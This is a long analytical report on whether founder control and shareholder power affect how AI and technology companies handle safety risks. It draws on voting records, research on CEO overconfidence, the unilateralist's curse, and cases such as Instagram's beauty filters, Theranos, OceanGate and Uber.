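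A rough comparison of votes on the climate proposal also suggests that Meta's dispersed investors are no more demanding than Amazon's. The proposal received 6.9% of the vote at Meta, where Zuckerberg held 66% of the votes represented at the meeting. If he voted against it, about 20% of the other votes were in favour, much the same as at Amazon.

The large index funds have become less willing to back such campaigns. BlackRock reported supporting 47% of environmental and social proposals in its 2021 voting year and about 4% in 2024, while Vanguard reported supporting none in the United States in 2024. These figures cover many subjects besides AI, but a proposal that the biggest index managers oppose has little chance of passing. Mishra attributes investors' declining support partly to better company disclosure and more prescriptive proposals, and partly to fear of a political backlash.

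Federal regulators have also made it harder for large shareholders to press companies for change. In February 2025 staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, warned that a fund with more than 5% of a company might have to make fuller disclosures if, for instance, it threatened to vote against directors unless the company adopted a policy. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended their meetings with companies while they studied the change.

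In November 2025 the SEC staff stopped giving their view on most attempts by companies to exclude shareholder proposals from their ballots. This probably made it easier for companies to keep proposals from a vote. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals. The staff agreed that it could exclude five, the filers withdrew three, and shareholders voted on the other four. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote. Apple's shareholders had no AI proposal to vote on in 2026, for the first time since 2023. Across all subjects, the number of shareholder proposals submitted fell from 951 to about 789, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026).

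The SEC went further on 16 September 2026 and proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. Its *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) argues that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority and that state law and companies' own documents should decide whether shareholders can put proposals in the proxy statement. According to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026), a filer would generally have to prepare and distribute its own voting materials unless state law or the company's rules gave shareholders that right. A large pension fund could afford to do this at a few companies, but an order of nuns probably could not.

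Microsoft has agreed to keep its existing conditions for shareholder proposals through 2027, at the request of a conservative activist, according to CNA's *Exclusive-Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026). Other companies don't have to do the same. Without the federal rule, dispersed investors could still replace directors, but they would lose their cheapest way of raising a specific danger with each other.

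### SpaceX and Tesla

Investors have more bargaining power before a company lists, because it still wants their money. On 13 May 2026, the California public pension fund CalPERS and the comptrollers of New York City and New York State, who oversee public pension money, wrote to Musk and two of his senior executives about SpaceX's planned listing. *‘It’s crazy’: SpaceX could set records as the least shareholder-friendly public company* (Tully, 2026) reports that they called the company's arrangements the most favourable to management ever brought to American markets at that scale.

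They objected to the shares with ten votes each and to a rule that, in effect, prevented anyone but Musk from dismissing him. They also objected to compulsory arbitration, which would keep shareholders' claims out of court. Another rule would require shareholders to hold 3% of the shares, worth about $45 billion at the expected valuation, to sue directors on the company's behalf.

SpaceX published its listing documents a week later with all of these provisions. It listed on 12 June and raised $75 billion. The pension funds were right about the loss of accountability, but Musk didn't need to compromise because enough other buyers wanted the shares. The complaints that Tully reports also didn't address the safety of xAI's models.

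Four days after the listing, SOC Investment Group complained to the SEC that SpaceX had not disclosed the departure of most of xAI's co-founders, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). It wanted to know whether their exit had reduced the value of xAI's assets. The reported complaint was about accounting, though the departures might also have raised questions about who was left to manage the risks.

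Investors have more influence at Tesla, where Musk has about a fifth of the votes. At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December 2026, CalPERS voted against Musk, the chair Robyn Denholm and a third director because it considered them not independent enough of the chief executive. Norway's fund voted for all three. Both funds opposed the executives' pay, which included about $158 billion of awards for Musk. Shareholders re-elected the directors and approved the pay, according to The Business Times' *Tesla chair steers clear of SpaceX deal at annual meeting* (2026).

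The Norwegian fund wanted Tesla to report total pay more clearly and executives to hold much of that pay in shares they could not sell for five to ten years, according to Trading Center's *Tesla, il fondo norvegese contesta i compensi ma sostiene 3 amministratori* (2026). Long lock-ups would reduce what an executive could gain from a brief rise in the share price, but not what he could gain by risking other people's safety. CalPERS's demand for independent directors is more directly relevant to AI risk, because a board that depends on its chief executive is unlikely to stop him. Even these two large, active investors disagreed about whether to remove anyone.

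Tesla's shareholders have also found that winning a vote may not be enough. In November 2025, 54% of the votes cast supported electing every director each year instead of every three years. ISS said a year later that the board should have responded with a binding proposal. Tesla answered that the change needed the support of two thirds of all outstanding shares, according to UA.News' *Tesla shareholders vote on re-election of chair Denholm* (2026). Unvoted shares count against such a change, so it is hard to pass without Musk's support, even though he doesn't hold a majority.

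### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's investors faced a board that had removed a chief executive they wanted to keep. A nonprofit controlled the company, and its directors had a duty to pursue its mission of benefiting humanity. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave the public no details, and Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the announcement.

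Investors could not vote the directors out, but the company depended on their money and on Microsoft's computing power. Several investors pressed for Altman's return, including Thrive Capital, which had been preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. On 20 November Microsoft said that it would hire Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to run a new AI laboratory. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman.

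Altman had his job back within five days of his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. Many employees probably acted out of loyalty, or anger at a decision nobody had explained. They also had money at stake, since the share sale might have collapsed. Investors' pressure worked largely because Microsoft could offer the staff jobs.

Sam Altman had no voting majority at OpenAI, yet he returned as chief executive less than a week after the board removed him. The episode suggests that investors will resist a board's intervention if it threatens the value of their investment, even when the board has clear legal authority to act. This weakens the claim that a chief executive without voting control is easy to correct.

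Altman's return to OpenAI was not a clear case of investors defeating a safety measure. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced him, said that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. In March 2024 OpenAI reported that WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the events for the new board, had found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had to leave, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, safety was part of the dispute, but the directors were not asking investors to accept a delay or a lost contract for the sake of safety.

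The investors did not believe they had to choose between a safer OpenAI and a more profitable one. They backed a leader they expected to make the company more valuable, so a chief executive fired for insisting on a costly delay could not assume they would back him too.

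## Overconfidence and the danger of relying on one person's judgement

Investors have rarely questioned how AI companies judge danger, so much depends on the judgement of the person in charge. Economists have studied how well chief executives judge takeovers and investments, where mistakes eventually affect profits or the share price. Their work suggests that founders are more prone than hired executives to overconfidence, a tendency to overrate one's own judgement or the odds of success.

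### Hubris in takeovers

A company that buys a listed company usually pays more than the market price. Roll (1986), in *The Hubris Hypothesis of Corporate Takeovers*, suggested that many buyers do so because they overestimate what the company is worth. Suppose the market correctly values a company at $10 billion, and several possible buyers make their own estimates, some too low and some too high. Those who estimate less than $10 billion drop out, because the owners would never sell for that. Only buyers who have overestimated the company's value make an offer.

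A buyer with hubris trusts his own valuation of a company when he should wonder why nobody else thought it was worth so much. Knowledge at Wharton's *CEO Overconfidence and the Urge to Merge* explains that executives who destroy value through takeovers may sincerely believe they are serving their shareholders.

To test this idea, researchers had to identify overconfident executives without judging them by how their decisions turned out. Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate used stock options, which let an executive buy the company's shares at a fixed price. Once his options vest, he usually has good reason to use them and sell the shares, because his job and reputation already depend on the company. If he holds valuable options anyway, he probably expects the share price to keep rising. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Executive Hubris Distorts Investment Decisions*, Malmendier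 and Tate studied chief executives at 477 large American companies between 1980 and 1994, looking for those who held options at least a year too long or habitually bought more of their company's stock.

Malmendier and Tate (2008) reported in *Who makes acquisitions?* that overconfident chief executives had 65% higher odds of making an acquisition. The effect was largest when the target was in a different line of business and the buyer did not need outside money. Investors also reacted worse to these executives' deals than to those of other chief executives, according to NBER's *CEO Overconfidence, Corporate Investment, and the Market's Reaction*.

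An executive might also keep his stock options to postpone tax, or because he correctly believes the shares are undervalued. Neither reason would easily explain why he makes worse acquisitions. Malmendier and Tate also used a separate measure based on how the press described each executive.

*CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (Malmendier and Tate, 2004) argues that overconfident executives invest too much when their company has plenty of cash. They cut back when they would have to raise money, because they think outside investors charge too much for it. The need for outside money therefore restrains an overconfident leader to some extent, though less so at a company as profitable as Meta.

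### Founders and powerful chief executives

*Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?* (Lee, Hwang and Chen, 2017) compares founder chief executives with hired ones at large American companies. Founders appeared more overconfident on all four measures: the tone of their tweets, the tone of their remarks to investors, their earnings forecasts, and how long they held stock options.

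Earnings forecasts are better evidence of overconfidence than cheerful tweets, which may be salesmanship. The company's actual earnings soon show whether a forecast was too high, and founders' forecasts more often were. Investors do not seem to notice this overconfidence and so tend to overvalue founders' companies, according to Outlook Business' *Disposable confidence*. If so, investors given more votes might still not correct the founder.

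*Does Founder CEO Status Affect Firm Risk Taking?*, which analyses a large survey of Chinese chief executives, also links founders to greater risk-taking and attributes it to overconfidence. But the link was weaker where the chief executive also chaired the board, so more formal power did not always go with more risk.

These studies concern business success, and a founder who overrates his company's prospects might still take the dangers of AI seriously. But before releasing a powerful model, he has to judge how well his staff have tested it and whether they can control it, and a founder who overrates his company is likely to misjudge that too.

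Even a founder who is not prone to optimism will sometimes be badly wrong. When several people share a decision, they usually compromise, and their errors partly cancel out. *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, 2005) reasoned that companies with a dominant chief executive should therefore have more extreme results, both good and bad. The study tested this on 336 of the largest American companies between 1992 and 1999. It counted chief executives as more powerful if they had founded the company, were the only manager on the board, or held all the top titles.

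Having a founder as chief executive had the most consistent effect on volatility. These companies' monthly stock returns were about 22% more volatile, after allowing for company age, size, debt and industry. On average, they were also more profitable and more highly valued. In industries where managers have little freedom, powerful chief executives made almost no difference to volatility. AI developers leave their leaders a great deal of freedom, so the effect there is probably relatively strong.

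Volatile companies might be more likely to keep their founders, which would produce the same pattern. After further tests, Adams and colleagues concluded that the evidence was consistent with power causing the volatility. Their sample included only companies that were still among the largest in 1998, so it probably left out some of the worst failures. But they measured power over the board and other managers, and many of the founders in the sample would not have controlled shareholder votes.

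Chief executives may also matter less than most people suppose. A study by Bris and Zargari found that they explain only about 2% of the variation in stock returns, according to Board Agenda's *Do we overestimate impact CEOs on company performance* (2021). This is a reason not to credit founders with all of their companies' success. It is less reassuring about safety, because a chief executive can personally decide whether to release a model, while share prices depend on many things that no executive controls.

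### Why better innovation may not mean better safety

Overconfidence can be useful to a company. *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh, 2012) found that between 1993 and 2003, companies with overconfident chief executives took on riskier projects and invested more in innovation. They also obtained more patents, and more frequently cited ones, even after accounting for research spending. A 2010 version of the paper reported that the advantage existed only in innovative industries, and that overconfidence was not associated with lower sales, profitability or market value.

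*CEO Overconfidence and Innovation* reached a similar result for the earlier period of 1980 to 1994. After an overconfident chief executive arrived, a company's patent count, weighted by citations, rose by 25% to 35%. The paper attributes this to these executives underestimating the chance of failure and so attempting things that others would not.

Overconfidence does much less harm in research than in safety decisions. If nine research projects fail and the tenth produces a valuable invention, the company may still profit overall, and it can stop funding the failures. If a developer releases ten models and is right that nine are safe, those nine cannot make up for a catastrophe caused by the tenth.

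An overconfident founder might invest heavily in new safety techniques, which would be a benefit, but he would probably also overrate how well they worked. The link between overconfidence and innovation was also stronger in more competitive industries, which is worrying for AI, where developers are already racing each other.

### Bias, spread and correction

Critics of founder control often treat three problems as one, though each has a different remedy. In the earlier example, a six-month delay is worth its cost if the chance of a hidden flaw is above 6%. Suppose the true chance is 10%.

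The founder may be biased toward underestimating danger. If founders typically estimate the risk at half its true level, they will put a 10% chance of harm at 5% and release the model. Replacing one founder with another or averaging their estimates would not help, because they all lean the same way. A founder needs evidence from someone without that bias, such as an outside tester with no stake in the release.

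Or founders may be right on average but differ widely. Suppose five of them put the chance at 2%, 5%, 10%, 14% and 19%. Their average of 10% is exactly right, yet two of the five would release the model. Pooling their estimates would solve this problem, but each founder normally decides alone.

A founder and a hired chief executive could underestimate a risk equally badly, but the founder's mistake would be harder to correct. If new tests then pointed to a flaw, the board could overrule or dismiss the hired executive, whereas a founder with a voting majority could replace the board.

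Some chief executives without a majority are also hard to challenge, but only for as long as directors and investors believe that nobody else could run the company. In their article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Aggarwal and Eldar argue that such influence should be subject to checks and balances even if it makes companies more valuable on average.

Of the three, voting control directly creates only the lack of correction. A founder with ordinary shares may be just as biased, and founders would still disagree if none of them had extra votes. Taking away a founder's majority would therefore do little about a first bad decision, but it could stop him from repeating it.

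### The unilateralist's curse

Wide disagreement becomes more dangerous when several companies can each release a harmful model. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the "unilateralist's curse", which can arise when any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. If each member relies on their own estimate of whether the action would do good, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group.

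One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but had not. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The curse has the same structure as Roll's explanation of takeovers, in which the buyer who has overestimated most makes the highest offer. But it needs no greed and no general tendency to optimism. If *N* people can each take a harmful action, and each independently has a chance *p* of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

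1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose that five developers could each release the same dangerous model, and that each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one proceeds is about 67%. If a release needed the agreement of three of the five, the chance would fall to about 6%.

A rule that prevents dangerous releases may also block safe ones. The table uses an assumed 20% chance of error in either direction for each developer.

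| Who decides | Chance that a dangerous model is released | Chance that a safe model is held back |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five can release it | 67% | 0.03% |
| One developer decides for all | 20% | 20% |
| A majority must agree | 6% | 6% |
| All five must agree | 0.03% | 67% |

Majority voting does well here because it follows the middle opinion, but bias weakens it. If overconfidence raised each developer's chance of wrongly judging the model safe from 20% to 30%, the chance of a dangerous release would rise to 83% without a vote and to 16% with one.

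The developers' errors are also unlikely to be independent, because the developers use similar tests and hire from the same small group of researchers. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, the chance of a dangerous release would be 20% with or without a vote. So the 67% is an upper figure for developers with this error rate, and the 6% depends on more independence than a real vote would probably have.

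Developers could reduce the risk without holding a vote. Bostrom and colleagues show that each developer should demand stronger evidence before acting than if no one else could act, and that the evidence should be stronger still when more developers are able to act. A founder who believes his model is safe should ask why his rivals have held back a similar one, though overconfident people are the least likely to ask this.

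### Whether dispersed ownership would help

The curse comes from the number of independent decisions, so replacing founders with hired chief executives would not remove it. If the managers of five widely held companies decided independently, each with the same 20% chance of error, the chance of a dangerous release would still be 67%.

Dispersed ownership would help if the same investors owned all five developers and made one decision for the whole group. The chance of a dangerous release would then fall to 20%, even if the investors were no wiser than a single developer. Founder control limits this benefit. If founders controlled three of the developers and common owners acted together at the other two, there would still be four independent decisions and a 59% chance of a dangerous release.

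Large investors have not tried to coordinate releases, so dispersed ownership has not yet reduced the unilateralist's curse. But it gives investors more room to attempt such coordination than founder control does.

Developers could also agree among themselves to wait. In 1974 American microbiologists stopped their research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its dangers. The pause lasted until February 1975, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines. A controlling founder may find it easier than a hired executive to join such a pause, but may find it just as easy to leave.

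A vote among developers would also be biased. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who thought a project too dangerous may never have acquired the means to carry it out, so a vote among those who can leaves out some of the strongest opponents. It also leaves out everyone else the decision affects. *Democratising AI* (2023) similarly argues for democratic checks on AI companies because competition and the prospect of large profits may lead a single company to make a rash decision.

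Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that the curse is less serious where institutions catch individual mistakes, as they often do. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials test for dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, weakly regulated activities and new technologies, and he considers future AI to be all three. His case for worrying about AI would be weaker if regulators could reliably stop a dangerous release.

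Some critics think acting alone has done more good than harm. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists people who defied majority opinion and were right, including Harriet Tubman, who led slaves to freedom, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues accept that conformity might not have improved history overall, though they suspect people remember the successes better than the failures. The critics may well be right about most inventions, but their argument is much weaker for a release that nobody can undo, because society cannot learn from the mistake and try again.

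### When a lone cautious founder would be right

Research on overconfidence suggests that founders who worry more than their investors are probably the exception. But such a founder can be right even when almost everyone else wants to go ahead.

A controlling founder may judge risk better than a majority of investors if the investors all make the same mistake. Suppose the founder, who knows the engineers, has a 20% chance of wrongly judging a release safe, and each investor has a 40% chance. If 101 investors reached their views independently, a majority would be wrong only about 2% of the time, and the founder should defer to them. If they all relied on the same analysts and company announcements, the majority would be wrong 40% of the time, and the founder would be the better judge.

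If the danger falls mainly on outsiders, a controlling founder does not need better judgement than the market, because share prices leave out that harm. He also does not have to be right most of the time. If a mistaken delay costs a few months' profit and a mistaken release causes a catastrophe, it may be reasonable to hold back several safe models to stop one dangerous one.

The founder's caution must also affect the outcome, and this is the hardest condition to meet. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms might make an enormously powerful bomb possible, and at first he decided to tell nobody. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, so his silence alone could not keep the idea secret. After war broke out, he feared that Germany was building a bomb and told colleagues about the idea, which helped start the British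 project.

A founder with close rivals is in much the same position. If one of the five developers in the example always refused to release the model, there would still be a 59% chance that at least one of the other four would release it. A founder's refusal would achieve far more if his company were a year ahead, because nobody else could release such a model during that year and others would have time to test his warning.

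## How founder-controlled technology firms treated internal risk warnings

Founders often hear of a danger first from their staff, and outsiders rarely learn how the founders respond. Lawsuits and official inquiries have made public the records of a few founder-led technology companies, mostly about decisions made before the current AI race. The important facts in each case are who gave the warning, what they said, who made the decision, how the founder's control affected it, and what followed.

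### Instagram and teenage wellbeing

In October 2019 Instagram started removing filters that mimic the results of cosmetic surgery and put off approving new ones, according to *Instagram is removing 'plastic surgery' filters* (2019). The next month Margaret Gould Stewart, a vice president of product design, asked senior colleagues to support banning such filters on Instagram and Facebook, because mental health experts worried about their effect on women and young people. *Massachusetts v. Meta*, the state's 2023 complaint, quotes the emails that followed. Instagram's head of policy, Karina Newton, wrote that teenage girls were by far the main users of these filters and that the outside experts were "nearly unanimous on the harm".

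Every executive on the thread supported the ban until one of them reported that Zuckerberg questioned whether the filters did real harm. Staff then prepared a briefing for a 2 April 2020 meeting with him, reporting that 21 independent experts generally considered the filters a cause for concern, especially for children and people with a history of mental illness. Zuckerberg cancelled the meeting, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General. On 1 April he rejected the ban by email and told staff to relax or lift the temporary one. He wrote that there was clear demand for the filters and that he had seen "no data" suggesting harm. Stewart replied that she would support his decision but did not think it was "the right call given the risks".

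This account comes from the states' allegations, not from a court's findings. Zuckerberg defended the decision under oath at a trial in Los Angeles, testifying that a complete ban seemed overly "paternalistic" (Hinchliffe, 2026, *Are Instagram beauty filters harming teen girls?*). Meta chose instead to allow filters that other people made, but not to make or recommend any itself. The company told The Hill in 2023 that it bans filters that directly promote cosmetic surgery.

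Reasonable people could disagree about the filters, since expert concern is weaker evidence than measured harm. But a leader who wants data on harm before taking a precaution will be slow to act on dangers that have not yet hurt anyone.

Zuckerberg could have overruled his staff about the filter without his extra votes, as any chief executive can. But those votes mattered to the people who disagreed with him, because they could have appealed only to a board whose members he could replace.

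The complaint describes other refusals that look more like ordinary budgeting, and a hired chief executive might well have made them too. In April 2019 a vice president, David Ginsberg, asked Zuckerberg to fund more engineers to work on compulsive use, loneliness and users comparing themselves with others, but the leadership team declined. In August 2021 Nick Clegg, who ran global affairs, told Zuckerberg that work on wellbeing was "under-staffed and fragmented". He allegedly got no answer for months, and the finance chief then turned down a smaller request because staff were scarce.

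Meta also tested hiding the number of likes on Instagram posts. Its researchers found that this reduced harmful comparisons and recommended adopting it in October 2020, but Meta made it optional instead. According to an internal document, only 0.72% of people hid the counts when they had to choose to, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. The complaint attributes Meta's decision to concern about revenue and time spent on the platform. However, the emails it quotes do not show that Zuckerberg made the decision, so this case is weaker evidence about founder control than the dispute over filters.

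### How the courts intervened

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and held that the companies had failed to warn users of risks they knew about. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. Meta's share of the damages was only $4.2 million, but thousands of similar claims are pending. New Mexico has separately won judgments of more than $900 million, and Meta is challenging the results in both states. DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta’s $17B settlement* (2026) describes the cases.

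The largest case began in August 2026, when a coalition of states took Meta to trial in Oakland. A whistleblower testified that Zuckerberg had ignored calls to put children's safety first, according to Law360's *Zuckerberg Can't Be Trusted On Kids' Safety Online, Jury Told*. Lawyers expected to call Zuckerberg, but Meta settled on 26 August, little more than a week into the trial. Meta denies wrongdoing, and the settlement does not establish that the allegations were true.

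Meta must pay the coalition $12.19 billion over ten years, and the amount rises to $17.1 billion only if other platforms accept similar terms, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). Kerr County Lead's *Federal judge approves Meta settlement sending over $1 billion to Texas* reports that Texas also gets more than $1 billion, which probably explains the $18 billion in the first headline.

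The settlement also bans Meta from showing users under 18 cosmetic-procedure filters or the number of likes, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The states thus reversed both of Meta's decisions for those users, but nearly six and a half years after Zuckerberg's email about the filters. Daily Journal reports that the judge approved the deal the same day, despite doubts about how it would protect teenagers whose parents do not monitor their accounts.

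Competition shaped the terms of Meta's settlement with the states. Meta argued that teenagers who face limits on one app move to another. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that the default daily limit for minors will fall from two hours to one if YouTube, TikTok and Snap take similar steps. Meta's payment will also rise if they do, apparently so that Meta pays less if its competitors don't adopt the restrictions.

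Shareholders had less success in changing how Meta was run. Pension funds with small stakes sued its leaders for allegedly ignoring a 2012 privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, which collected $5 billion from the company in 2019. The two sides settled in July 2025 on the second day of the trial, before Zuckerberg was due to testify. A person familiar with the talks expected insurance to cover the cost, according to LiFO's *Έκλεισε εξωδικαστικά η υπόθεση για τις ευθύνες της Meta*, a Greek news report. The lawsuit left Zuckerberg in control, though it may have made directors more careful.

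### Theranos, OceanGate and Uber

Theranos claimed it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. In 2008 two executives warned a director that Elizabeth Holmes, the company's founder, was exaggerating future revenue. The journalist John Carreyrou later reported that the board decided to replace her as chief executive, but she talked the directors out of it and then fired both executives.

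When warnings about patients reached Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of Theranos, she already held shares with 100 votes each and more than 99% of all votes. The laboratory director, Adam Rosendorff, testified that he had told her before the public launch in 2013 that the tests were not ready. In 2014 an employee, Tyler Shultz, sent her evidence of failed quality checks. Her deputy, Sunny Balwani, rejected it scornfully, and Shultz resigned. His grandfather, the former secretary of state George Shultz, sat on the board and believed Holmes.

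Another former employee, Erika Cheung, wrote to federal regulators in 2015. Inspectors found practices that put patients in immediate danger, and Theranos withdrew two years of results from its own testing device. In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the charges about patients. Balwani was later convicted on both sets of charges. Because Theranos was a fraud, it is a poor guide to how an honest founder treats a warning she disagrees with. It is better evidence about whether a board can correct a founder. The directors could have removed Holmes in 2008 but backed down, and by 2014 they no longer had the votes.

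Stockton Rush, the co-founder and chief executive of OceanGate, seems to have believed in his product. In January 2018 his director of marine operations, David Lochridge, reported that the company had not properly checked the carbon-fibre hull of Titan, a submersible that was to carry paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. OceanGate dismissed him within days. Two months later, industry experts warned in a letter that the company's experimental approach could end in catastrophe. Titan imploded in June 2023, killing Rush and the four others on board.

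A US Coast Guard inquiry concluded in August 2025 that the deaths were preventable and that Rush's negligence contributed to them. It found that OceanGate had threatened to dismiss staff to keep them quiet and had failed to investigate signs of hull damage after its 2022 dives. It also criticised officials for responding slowly to Lochridge's 2018 complaint. Rush's formal voting power is less well documented than Holmes's, so the case shows a founder's authority over staff more clearly than the effect of his shares.

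OceanGate also shows why a founder's wish to survive is not a reliable safeguard. Rush piloted Titan himself, risking his life along with his passengers'. He did not believe the people who told him the hull was unsafe, so the risk to his own life did not make him cautious.

Uber's conduct under Travis Kalanick supports a narrower conclusion, because the warning it received concerned trade secrets rather than safety. In 2016, investigators hired by Uber's lawyers reported that Anthony Levandowski, an engineer whose start-up Uber was buying, had kept files from his former employer, Google. Uber completed the purchase anyway, and Google's sister company Waymo sued. Kalanick testified that he had not read the report, and the purchase alone does not prove that he knowingly overrode the warning.

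In June 2017, after months of scandal over workplace harassment and other misconduct at Uber, five major investors demanded that Travis Kalanick resign as chief executive, and he resigned within a day. Press reports at the time said that he and his allies still held a majority of the votes. But Uber was losing billions of dollars and depended on investors for money, so he could not ignore them.

### Costly caution at Google and Facebook

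In 2006 Google launched a search service in mainland China that censored its results as the government required. In late 2009 its security staff discovered that hackers in China had broken into its systems and tried to read the email of human rights activists. Google announced in January 2010 that it would no longer censor results, and in March it redirected Chinese users to its uncensored site in Hong Kong.

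Page, Brin and the hired chief executive, Eric Schmidt, together held about two thirds of the votes. According to press accounts, Brin was the strongest supporter of withdrawal and Schmidt wanted to stay. This is unusually direct evidence for the founder argument, because a founder and a hired executive faced the same decision with the same facts, and the founder was more willing to give up business.

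Google gave up little in the short term, however. Analysts put its Chinese revenue at a few hundred million dollars a year, out of nearly $24 billion worldwide, and its shares fell less than 1% the day after the January announcement. Google was also far behind its Chinese rival Baidu and had its own secrets to protect from hackers. The larger loss was future growth in what was already the world's biggest internet market.

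The decision did not bind the company either. In 2018, while Page and Brin still controlled the votes, journalists revealed that Google was developing Dragonfly, a censored search app for China. Hundreds of employees protested, and Google told Congress in 2019 that it had ended the project.

Facebook's decisions in 2017 and 2018 look more expensive. In November 2017, after Russian operatives had used the platform to influence American voters, Zuckerberg told investors that spending on security would reduce profits. Facebook planned to double its safety and security staff to 20,000 and forecast that total expenses would grow 45% to 60% in 2018. Its shares fell about 2% the next day. In January 2018 he said Facebook would show people more posts from friends and family and fewer from businesses and publishers, and that he expected them to spend less time on it. The shares fell about 4.5%.

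The biggest share price fall came in July 2018, when Facebook warned that revenue growth would slow and that its operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, would drop to the mid-30s over several years. The shares fell 19% in a day, cutting the company's market value by about $119 billion. Facebook blamed not only security spending but also currency movements, new privacy options and a shift towards formats that earned less advertising money. Profit still rose by 39% that year, although the operating margin fell from 50% to 45%.

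Zuckerberg could take these losses without fearing for his job, as the theory of founder control predicts. But he had strong reasons besides conscience to act. Facebook's lawyer was testifying to Congress about Russian interference the day Zuckerberg announced the spending, more than a year after the company's security team first noticed Russian activity.

The news feed change had mixed motives too. Zuckerberg presented it as a sacrifice for users' wellbeing, but internal documents that the Wall Street Journal published in 2021 suggest that Facebook was also worried because people were commenting and posting less. Its researchers warned in the documents that the new ranking rewarded angry posts. According to the newspaper, Zuckerberg resisted a proposed fix in 2020 if it would noticeably reduce users' interactions. Facebook disputed that account and said the change had not caused the world's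 divisions.

### Why the known cases mislead

Disasters lead to inquiries and lawsuits, while a leader who quietly cancels a dangerous product usually leaves no public record. Suppose that leaders override a fraction *q* of serious warnings. Let *d* be the chance that an overridden warning becomes public and *r* the chance that a heeded one does. The share of known cases in which the leader overrode the warning is then

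*qd* / [*qd* + (1 − *q*)*r*]

Suppose leaders override 20% of internal warnings, and outsiders learn of 30% of the overridden warnings but only 2% of the heeded ones. Overridden warnings would then make up about 79% of the cases outsiders know about (0.06 / 0.076), almost four times the actual rate.

Famous founders also attract more reporters. If the press were twice as likely to discover an overridden warning at a founder's company, founders would appear twice as reckless as hired executives who behaved identically. The public record also overstates caution, because companies publicise restraint that makes them look good. Google and Facebook both announced their sacrifices, and Zuckerberg himself said that Meta had delayed its Muse AI agent for safety, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). False alarms are missing from the record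 as well, because they don't lead to inquiries.

Companies without a controlling founder, such as Boeing and General Motors, have also overridden warnings. In 2005, General Motors engineers considered repairs for an ignition switch that could shut off a moving car's engine and disable its airbags, but the company rejected the repairs, partly because of cost. It did not begin recalling the cars until 2014, and a compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. An inquiry the company commissioned found that committees had passed the problem around for years without telling the most senior executives.

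Removing Uber's founder and his extra votes was not enough to fix its poor safety culture. By early 2018 the company had replaced Kalanick with a hired chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, and abolished its extra-vote shares. That March a manager, Robbie Miller, warned executives in the self-driving unit that its test cars were routinely having accidents. Five days later one of the cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone and that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed to the crash.

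A fair comparison would start with warnings that staff recorded before anyone knew the outcome, at companies with and without controlling founders. Researchers would match the warnings by seriousness, strength of evidence and the cost of acting on them, then follow all of them, including those that proved mistaken. The coal mine study could do something like this because inspectors logged violations whether or not anyone died. Technology companies publish no similar record of their employees' objections.

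### Who could have stopped the decision

The cases cannot show whether founders ignore more warnings than other leaders, but they do show who had the power to overrule each decision.

| Decision | Who could have overruled it | What changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Theranos keeps testing patients, 2014 | Regulators, but no director or investor against Holmes's votes | Federal inspection, 2015 |
| OceanGate keeps its hull design, 2018 | Regulators; possibly the board | Loss of Titan, 2023 |
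| Instagram allows the filters, 2020 | Courts and lawmakers, but nobody inside Meta | Settlement with the states, 2026 |
| General Motors rejects the repairs, 2005 | Senior executives and the board, had they known | Recall, 2014 |
| Uber keeps testing its cars, 2018 | The chief executive and the board | Fatal crash, 2018 |

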